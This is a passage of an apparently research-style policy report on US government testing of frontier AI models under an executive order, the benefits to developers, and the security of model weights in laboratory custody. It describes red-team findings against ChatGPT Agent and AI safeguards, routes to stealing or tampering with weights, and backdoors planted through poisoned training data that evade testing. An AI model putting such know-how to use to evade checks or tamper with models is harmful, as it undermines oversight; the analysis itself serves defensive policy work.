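CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of danger, but the testing provisions of Executive Order 14409 cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review under the order. Testing for biological and chemical risks still depends on CAISI's agreements and any others that developers make. The order does not name CAISI, but it requires the agencies designing the process to consult the commerce secretary through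 the director of NIST.

The White House issued the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the new process. The Defense Department acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

These agencies must first develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns this determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

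That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that nobody outside the process can then catch the NSA's errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared agencies still make the final decision.

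The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer that asks about a model may learn that the model is covered without learning how it scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can refuse to give the government access to a model but cannot refuse to have the model labeled as covered, Breaking Defense reported.

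The developer of a covered model may give the federal government access to it for up to 30 days. The arrangement must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks or misuses the model. The order does not specify whether officials use the model on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights, and it does not mention versions with reduced safeguards. The developer and the government would have to settle both points in the framework or in a separate agreement.

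### When the 30 days begin

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", who may receive the model well before the public. Many reports are imprecise about this timing. Breaking Defense describes 30 days before publication in which both the government and the partners have access, and Fortune places the 30 days before public release. The Federation of American Scientists and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* follow the order's wording.

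Counting the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, rather than from its public release, can give the government access a month or more earlier. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks and software companies on 31 May and to the public on 30 June. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 May, 30 days before the partners'. If the 30 days preceded public release instead, the government's access would begin on 31 May, the same day as the partners'.

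The partner stage matters because it can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. When Anthropic discovered how well Claude Mythos could find vulnerabilities, it held back the model's release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations and people in cyber defence for this purpose. Under the order's timetable, the government would see a comparable model before that group did.

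However, the order does not require a partner stage. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner, but the text does not specify how to count the 30 days if a developer releases a covered model straight to the public. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the wording.

President Trump rejected an earlier draft, which provided for 90 days, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because he thought developers could comply without delaying new models. They can do so only if the government tests a model while the developer is still preparing to release it. If officials find a serious fault on the last day, the developer has to either delay the model or release it with the fault.

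### Who the trusted partners are

The developer and the government choose the partners together. Under Section 3, the purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An earlier part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could use such a model to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals have anything as capable.

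The order contains no criteria for selecting partners and does not specify who makes the decision when the developer and the government disagree. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Without published criteria, a company that has to wait for the public release cannot tell how it could have qualified.

The order bars the use of section 3 to impose compulsory licensing, but it does not cancel the government's powers under other laws. The same month, officials used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

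### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained or when developers would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because attackers could use them to evaluate their own tools. The case is weaker for the rules on how a developer applies or how long a review takes.

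Officials met the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to go through the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in the Fortune report *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini wrote that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and she described the document under discussion as the current draft. The official who called it complete may have meant only that a version existed by the deadline and that the companies could still ask for changes.

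The press has reported a few of its terms. Campus Technology, citing Politico, wrote that the White House had agreed to the three developers' request to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a developer compares two versions of a product, often by giving them to different groups of users. If the exemption covers tests with ordinary users, some members of the public might use a version of a covered model before the government has finished testing it.

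The framework also reportedly leaves out open models. This is a significant omission if an open model reaches the same level of hacking ability, because its developer cannot correct or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A review before release would be the last chance to find a dangerous fault while the developer could still act on it.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the government's records on the framework and sued to obtain them. It received 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

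### The models that have gone through review

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case under the new framework. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process productive, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He acknowledged that the review was optional and said, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

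Neither report gives the length or results of the review, or says which officials carried it out. They also do not establish that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. A designation seems likely, because Astra was the first OpenAI model that the company rated "critical" for cyber capability. But the government uses a separate threshold, which, unlike OpenAI's, is not public.

Officials had reviewed other models before the framework was ready. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, and OpenAI worked closely with officials before it introduced GPT-5.6 that month. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the process in those weeks as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines. These early reviews do not show how the finished framework works.

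There may be other cases that nobody has announced. According to CBS News, neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

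## What does a developer gain?

The best-documented gain is help finding faults. In 2025 government testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies fixed them, in one case within a day. A developer can also learn from weapons experts which conversations are dangerous, and from scientists where its models fail. It may gain contracts and influence too, though there is less evidence for that. Several of these gains came from products the public could already use, and none clearly required the developer to hand over its weights.

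### A classifier for nuclear questions

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which questions are dangerous, but the government's weapons experts cannot share secrets with it. Anthropic and the NNSA therefore agreed on warning signs that the NNSA could share without revealing the secrets behind them.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024 with an evaluation of a model in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic described as a first for a frontier developer. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read.

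Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It had to protect its users' data, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts it generated from examples the NNSA had supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process. They announced the result in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

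In a preliminary test, according to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It sorted 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Those percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so a set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4 per cent. Real conversations are mostly harmless, so even a low rate matters. If users had 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 100 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases.

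The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic described no other successful catches and gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real use.

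The list of warning signs is a gain for Anthropic, which could not have consulted classified knowledge by itself. How much the list improved the classifier is unknown, because Anthropic did not publish a comparison with one built from open literature. Other developers could also benefit, since Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

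### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether a model could help people do laboratory biology. OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices follow harmless procedures with help from GPT-4o, including a voice system it had not yet released. A novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next. OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" towards creating biological threats, but only on written tasks (Axios, *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024).

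Los Alamos scientists published the results 17 months later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten novices and no experts. Volunteers typed questions to o1 instead of using the voice and video system, which volunteers in early trials had found distracting. That system also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

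The ten were laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. They had to put a gene into *E. coli* so that it would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each could try twice.

| Result | Internet only | o1 and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
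| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on every line, but only by one or two people. If o1 made no difference, its users would still have a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which made the two groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded only that the results were consistent with uplift. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had said more confidently that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

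OpenAI learned that novices made mistakes when its model described equipment, so a developer might limit misuse by having the model refuse to give specific instructions for laboratory machines. The study also cost OpenAI little, since Los Alamos paid for the research and OpenAI supplied access and technical advice. But o1 had been public for about a year when the results appeared, although OpenAI may have heard them privately much sooner. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider such experiments too slow to repeat for every new model. They recommend running a few large ones and using the findings to design quicker tests.

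A developer does not need a national laboratory to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the group with only the internet. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, and the researchers could not rule out a modest benefit overall. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

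OpenAI has also used private partners. It says it worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how well GPT-5 could improve a laboratory procedure.

### Faults found before attackers use them

The strongest evidence comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and software for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. A skilled attacker could have used these to control the computers available to the agent during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

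CAISI found these flaws in a product people were already using, so its early access did not keep the flaws out of the release. OpenAI gained a chance to fix them before an attacker found them, assuming none already had.

UK AISI started testing the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons in May 2025, and continued through the release of both that summer. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's settings, and to others by retraining the classifiers or correcting how it enforced its policies. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI tested the safeguards again as OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Anyone developing a general way to bypass them would probably have triggered enough warnings to lose their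 account.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. One weakness pointed to a fault in the basic design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that case, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company did not say how many weaknesses there were or how long the fixes took.

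Both companies attributed much of the success to unusually deep access. The testers had unreleased safeguards, models without protections and internal documents. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI worked. It acknowledged that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures without such help. The public was therefore less exposed than the number of reports suggests, although a determined attacker might eventually have found some of the same faults.

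It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit depended on the testers being from the government. OpenAI had other outside groups test its biological safeguards, and Anthropic rewards members of the public who report weaknesses. A private team with the same access might have done as well on some of the work, but for other parts, the government's knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers would be hard to replace.

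The testers have publicly supported these accounts without publishing their own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The one-day repair time and the number of reports come from OpenAI, and both companies could leave out embarrassing findings.

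### Feedback from scientists

At the session on 28 February 2025, scientists at nine national laboratories tried models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports about 1,500 attendees, more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. The main models were new but already public. OpenAI had launched o3-mini about a month before, and Anthropic had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that week, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

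The scientists brought hard problems and could recognise a wrong answer, so their criticism is more useful than an ordinary customer's. Paul Baity of Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a model to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation. It wrote the first files quickly but got the particle's spin wrong and could not identify which other files needed changing. Baity got working code after spending most of the day correcting it. He told Plata and Yazak, in *It's Time to Jam*, that for moderately complex programs, guiding the model probably takes as long as writing the code. His colleague Chuntian Cao got reasonable answers about how water scatters X-rays, but no solution to the unsolved problem she had brought.

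Other scientists were more impressed. Bob Runkle, a manager at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory who had thought little of earlier AI tools, was stunned by the quality of the results. "This day won over a lot of AI skeptics," his colleague Nathan Hodas said in the laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). Winning over skeptics may have been as valuable to OpenAI and Anthropic as the criticism.

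It is unclear whether the feedback improved any model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models* reports that participants recorded their prompts, the answers and their own analysis, and that the laboratory hoped to use such problems in future tests. OpenAI promised a follow-up report. When the company referred back to the session in December 2025 and July 2026, it mentioned the feedback but cited no report and named no resulting change.

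An earlier session shows why opinions collected in this way may be of limited use to a developer. In November 2024, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory held 180 conversations with o1-preview and then rated the experience. Only 21 per cent thought such models gave notably novel solutions. *EAIRA* (2025), a paper on evaluating models as research assistants, reports that the ratings did not identify which scientific skills were strong or weak. The paper therefore analyses the conversations themselves, using the 125 that were judged complete and difficult enough.

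### Contracts, credibility and a voice in the rules

There is clearer public evidence that developers spend money on the national laboratories than that they earn any from them. In July 2026 OpenAI promised $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers in the Genesis Mission. It also offered participants a 75 per cent discount on up to $10 million in use of its models. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) adds that trusted laboratory leaders will get some models and features early so that they can prepare to use them. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) reports that by October technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium.

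A company may reasonably expect some of these researchers to become paying customers. Scientists who have built their methods around one developer's model will find it inconvenient to switch, and Los Alamos's experience with o3 suggests they come to rely on such tools quickly. When OpenAI announced the Venado agreement, it was open about wanting more government work, saying it looked forward to "developing future projects together" and saw a chance to help guide how AI reshapes world politics. It later won its Pentagon agreement, but no public evidence shows that its work with the laboratories was the reason.

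Credibility is even harder to measure. In a TechRadar commentary, *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, Schwartz argued that an official "stamp of approval" would help people trust OpenAI's models, and that the company would not want competitors to get one first. That is plausible, but CAISI does not appear to offer a stamp. When NIST announced the 2026 agreements, it mentioned better products and better-informed officials, but not a certificate for models that do well. A developer can still advertise that the government tested its model, and customers may take this for approval.

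Developers have a say in the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the White House's draft testing framework and reportedly got the exemption they wanted for A/B tests. OpenAI has also argued publicly that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. Schwartz worried that OpenAI's lobbying could weaken the independence that makes such testing valuable.

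Early access did not necessarily produce this influence. Officials would probably consult the largest AI companies anyway. Meta and Nvidia attended the August 2026 meeting about the framework, though neither was among the developers in CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026. OpenAI had cooperated but still restricted a new model in June 2026 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

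### Which gains depend on the kind of access

Early access is essential only when the developer wants to change something before release. The table compares the access used in each documented case with the access needed to produce the gain.

| Gain | Access in the documented case | Needs early access? | Needs weight custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Claude in a secure setting, including a Top Secret evaluation | No | Not clearly; a classified cloud may be enough |
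| Evidence from laboratory biology | o1, with typed questions | Only if the results should influence the release | No |
| Faults repaired before release | Unreleased safeguards and models without protections | Yes | No |
| Faults repaired after release | The public product, with earlier access to study it | No, but it can speed up the work | No |
| Feedback from scientists | New models, mostly public | Only for changes before launch | No |
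| Contracts and influence | Everything from cloud discounts to the copy of o3 on Venado | Not shown | Not shown |

For the nuclear classifier, the secure setting mattered more than early access to the model. An NNSA expert could have learned much the same from a public version of Claude if she could type sensitive questions without exposing them. Anthropic has not said whether the government held the weights during that work.

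Giving a research body custody of the weights may even reduce what a developer learns. When a scientist uses a model in OpenAI's cloud, the company can study failures directly, within the limits of its contract. It cannot do this when the model runs on Venado, and its cleared staff may be unable to share what they hear with the colleagues who train the next model. In return, OpenAI gains users who do secret work and experience installing a model for them. OpenAI has not published a figure for what these commercial advantages are worth.

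### What an independent check would look like

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers or from government bodies that worked with them. To check the nuclear classifier, an outside team with security clearances could write prompts that Anthropic had never seen, most of them harmless, as in real use. The team could run them through both that classifier and one built only from public information. The difference in results would show what the NNSA's list had added.

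After a fault in a developer's safeguards is repaired, CAISI and UK AISI could publish its severity, the date of the report and the date they confirmed the repair, leaving out the methods. If a private team had identical access, any serious fault that only the government testers found would be evidence of their particular value.

Scientists' feedback would be easier to test. The laboratories could give a developer half of their difficult problems and keep the other half private. If its next model improved much more on the shared half, the developer probably trained on those problems. Similar progress on both halves would be better evidence that the feedback helped, but the laboratories would also have to test other companies' models on the private half, since newer models tend to improve even without the laboratories' feedback.

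## Can weights in government custody be kept safe, and can either side check?

A classified laboratory can guard weights well against outsiders because its network is not connected to the internet. But every copy gives thieves another target, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Checking is harder. Either side can confirm that two files are identical, but a laboratory cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a model, and a developer cannot prove that nobody has made another copy of its weights.

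### Why a developer cannot recall a copy

A developer that gives a laboratory its model weights cannot later confirm that the laboratory no longer has them, the way it could by collecting a machine it had lent. Weights are stored in a file, which someone can copy without disturbing the original, and the copy works just as well. The laboratory can sign a statement that it has erased its file, and the developer can even watch the erasure, but there may be another copy that the developer doesn't know about. Trade-secret law may let the developer sue whoever took the weights, but a court cannot have a copy erased if nobody can find it.

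The size of the file helps defenders a little, because sending it over a network takes time. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, makes a file of about 1.05 terabytes. At eight bits per byte, sending that file over a link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 2.3 hours. However, the file also fits on a 2-terabyte drive small enough for a pocket. If each parameter takes two bytes, both the file size and the transfer time double.

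Model weights are too large to memorise, and a transfer lasting hours should stand out if someone is watching the network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore describes weights as unusually defensible compared with ideas or algorithms, which an employee can remember.

Running a model from stolen weights costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief might also work out the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, from the structure of the weights.

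Encryption offers a partial substitute for recall. The laboratory could store the weights encrypted, and the developer could control the decryption key. If the developer withheld the key the next time the machine started, the laboratory could not use the stored copy. On an isolated network, though, the laboratory cannot request a key from the developer's servers, so the key system would have to be on site, where the developer has less control. Withholding the key also would not disable a copy that someone had already decrypted.

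### How someone could steal or alter the weights

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Isolating the network blocks many remote methods, but people still have to bring in software updates and documents, and an attacker can hide malicious code in them. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and lists Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches.

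The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about never became public.

However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of their time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given up sole control of the weights, as it does when a government laboratory takes custody.

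Insiders are a danger wherever the weights are stored. A scientist can question a model without access to the weights file, but an administrator who maintains the machine may be able to copy the file. A laboratory can therefore let thousands of people use a model while giving very few of them access to its weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit that access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

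An intruder who cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to change them. A foreign spy might alter a model so that it overlooks a certain kind of error in weapons calculations and otherwise behaves normally. If the public can already use the model, such a change could be worth more to the spy than a stolen copy. RAND's 2024 work dealt only with theft. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent both theft and tampering. It comes from a nonprofit task force that includes government specialists and security staff from AI developers.

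Fine-tuning can produce a more dangerous version of a model even when the laboratory does it for a good reason. If testers remove a model's refusals to study its knowledge of chemistry, the laboratory has two versions to protect, and a thief who takes the altered one gets a model whose refusals are already gone. A thief could also remove the safeguards from an ordinary copy and distribute the result widely, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns.

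A thief can avoid the security around the main copy of a model's weights by stealing a less protected copy, such as a backup on an ordinary server. Administrators create extra copies when they make backups, replace failing drives and move files to new machines. At Los Alamos, the devices that carried o3's weights into the laboratory may have held a second copy until someone erased them, and moving the model to the laboratory's next supercomputer would create another.

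### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacks it should stop. People now usually discuss weight security in terms of these levels. RAND based them partly on interviews with 32 experts and intended them as rough benchmarks, not as a certification standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
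|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a record of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers, and encrypted when they travel |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying; approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights while the model runs |
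| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

At SL5, RAND calls for an isolated network, supervision of everyone who approaches the weights, and strict limits on who supplies the hardware and software. It wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

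Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 to help developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly expert people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in an enclave, a small protected network within a larger isolated one. Staff can run only tested and approved programs there, and at least two authorised people must be present in the secure area.

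The enclave also has a physical limit on outgoing data, meant to prevent theft even if other defences fail. If the limit were 1 megabit per second, copying out the 1.05-terabyte model would take about 97 days, but the link could still carry about 40 answers of 500 words every second. That would give guards time to notice a theft without slowing the scientists much. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would interfere with legitimate use.

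By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that it says developers and governments could build "today using proven technologies". The facilities would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as designed.

These facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software and little connection to the outside, whereas the network in Thiergart and colleagues' draft also has to support training and research. A weapons laboratory that wants answers from a fixed model has similar needs, and RAND recommends the design for national security work. But RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping first, so it is claiming that such a facility is feasible, not that one has withstood an attack.

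Strong protection also limits what a laboratory can do with its copy of the weights. A laboratory may want the weights so it can fine-tune the model or study how it works inside. Thiergart and colleagues would allow both in the enclave, but staff could not write and run code there interactively, as researchers normally do. Fine-tuning would probably be even harder with the fixed software in RAND's design. These restrictions matter little to a laboratory that only wants to query the model privately.

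There is no official certificate that a developer could demand. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), an initial draft of guidance from NIST and CAISI published in July 2026, draws on experience with supercomputers. NIST also held a workshop that month with talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). There appears to be no public assessment of Venado against any of these levels.

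### Is a classified laboratory safer than the developer?

A well-run classified laboratory can probably protect weights from outside hackers better than a developer can. A developer has to connect its models to the internet to serve customers, and in 2024 RAND did not think ordinary commercial security could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. A laboratory can isolate its machine because its users are on site or on the same secure network.

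The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the laboratories' parent agency, has had serious breaches, though the known ones did not reach classified systems. In 2020 suspected Russian hackers got into its unclassified systems, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2020). In July 2025 attackers entered its network through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, an Energy Department spokesman confirmed (Cyber Daily, *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation*, 2025).

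An unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) said no classified or sensitive information was known to have leaked in the attack. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft had found three Chinese groups exploiting the SharePoint flaw. Microsoft was still investigating other attackers, so this finding does not establish who entered the NNSA's network.

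The attack began affecting the department on 18 July, about two months after o3's weights arrived at Los Alamos. If Venado joined its classified network only in August, as Vox reported, the weights were outside that network during the attack. There is no public evidence that the attackers reached Venado. But a classified network protects a machine only once it has joined, so a developer should ask where its weights will be from the day they arrive.

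Auditors have also found weaknesses closer to the classified work. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six basic cybersecurity practices at the NNSA. The agency had fully adopted only four in its traditional computing, which includes systems for designing weapons, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. GAO also found little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information, which matters if outside companies help maintain a machine that holds model weights.

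A later GAO review found that the Energy Department's insider-threat programme, started in 2014, still lacked seven required measures even after independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, HSToday reports. GAO recommended that the department track its responses to such findings, but in March 2026 it still listed that recommendation as only partly addressed.

Developers have a poor record too. RAND cites hackers who stole Microsoft's source code and others who could have altered Google's, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that hackers later broke into Microsoft's email. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers' researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Some developers have promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders,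 which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment.

It's harder to say which side is better protected against its own staff. The government can investigate an employee's past much more thoroughly than a company can. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible in the private sector, and they doubt that it is enough for SL5. But the GAO findings show that the government does not always use its advantages.

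Even if the laboratory is more secure than the developer, giving it a copy increases the total risk of theft, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose the developer has a 2 per cent chance of having a model's weights stolen in a year and the laboratory has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one is almost 3 per cent. A developer might accept the added risk for a model like o3, which the public could already use and newer models soon overtook. The theft of an unreleased model would harm the developer much more.

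### How a laboratory can check the model

A laboratory that tests a model before release needs to know whether the public later gets the same one. If it has the weights file, it can calculate the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit. The developer does the same with the weights it releases. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

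Most testers never receive the file, however, so they have to trust the developer to hash the model it is actually running. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as the developer storing the weights in a more compact form. And because the hash covers only the weights, the developer can change the public product's filters and standing instructions without changing the hash.

Hardware attestation can give a remote tester better evidence. When a machine starts, its security chip calculates hashes of the software the machine loads and signs them with a secret key built into the hardware. The tester checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of a program that both sides have inspected. A match shows that a genuine machine loaded that program, provided nobody has stolen the signing key or defeated the chip.

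Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to make such evidence useful to parties that do not fully trust each other. Everyone should be able to read the program's source code. Someone could still add hidden functions when converting the code into a working program, so each side does the conversion itself and checks that the results are identical. The laboratory can then confirm that the program does not send the laboratory's questions to the developer, and the developer can confirm that the program does not leak the weights.

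The program in this design is a general loader that can run different models, so attesting it does not necessarily show which model it loaded. The loader would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed document. The tester would still need a way to confirm that the answers it receives came from that machine, such as an encrypted connection that only the attested program can open.

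Neither hashes nor attestation can show that a model has no hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a fault that someone deliberately puts in a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the trigger can be any five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. A laboratory testing a million of them every second would need about three million years to try them all. It could start with likely phrases, but finding nothing would still be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

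The developer may not know about the backdoor either. An attacker could plant it by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best defences are still insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A laboratory that has the weights can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, which gives it more chances to notice something strange. It can also ask another developer's model the same questions and have a physicist investigate any differences in the answers, though the two models may share a fault.

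### How a developer can check its weights

The developer can use hashes too, to check that the laboratory's file is unaltered. Its staff could hash the weights on delivery, then return six months later to hash the file again and compare the results. Even if the hashes match, the laboratory may have been running a fine-tuned version instead, and someone may have copied the file, since copying doesn't change its hash.

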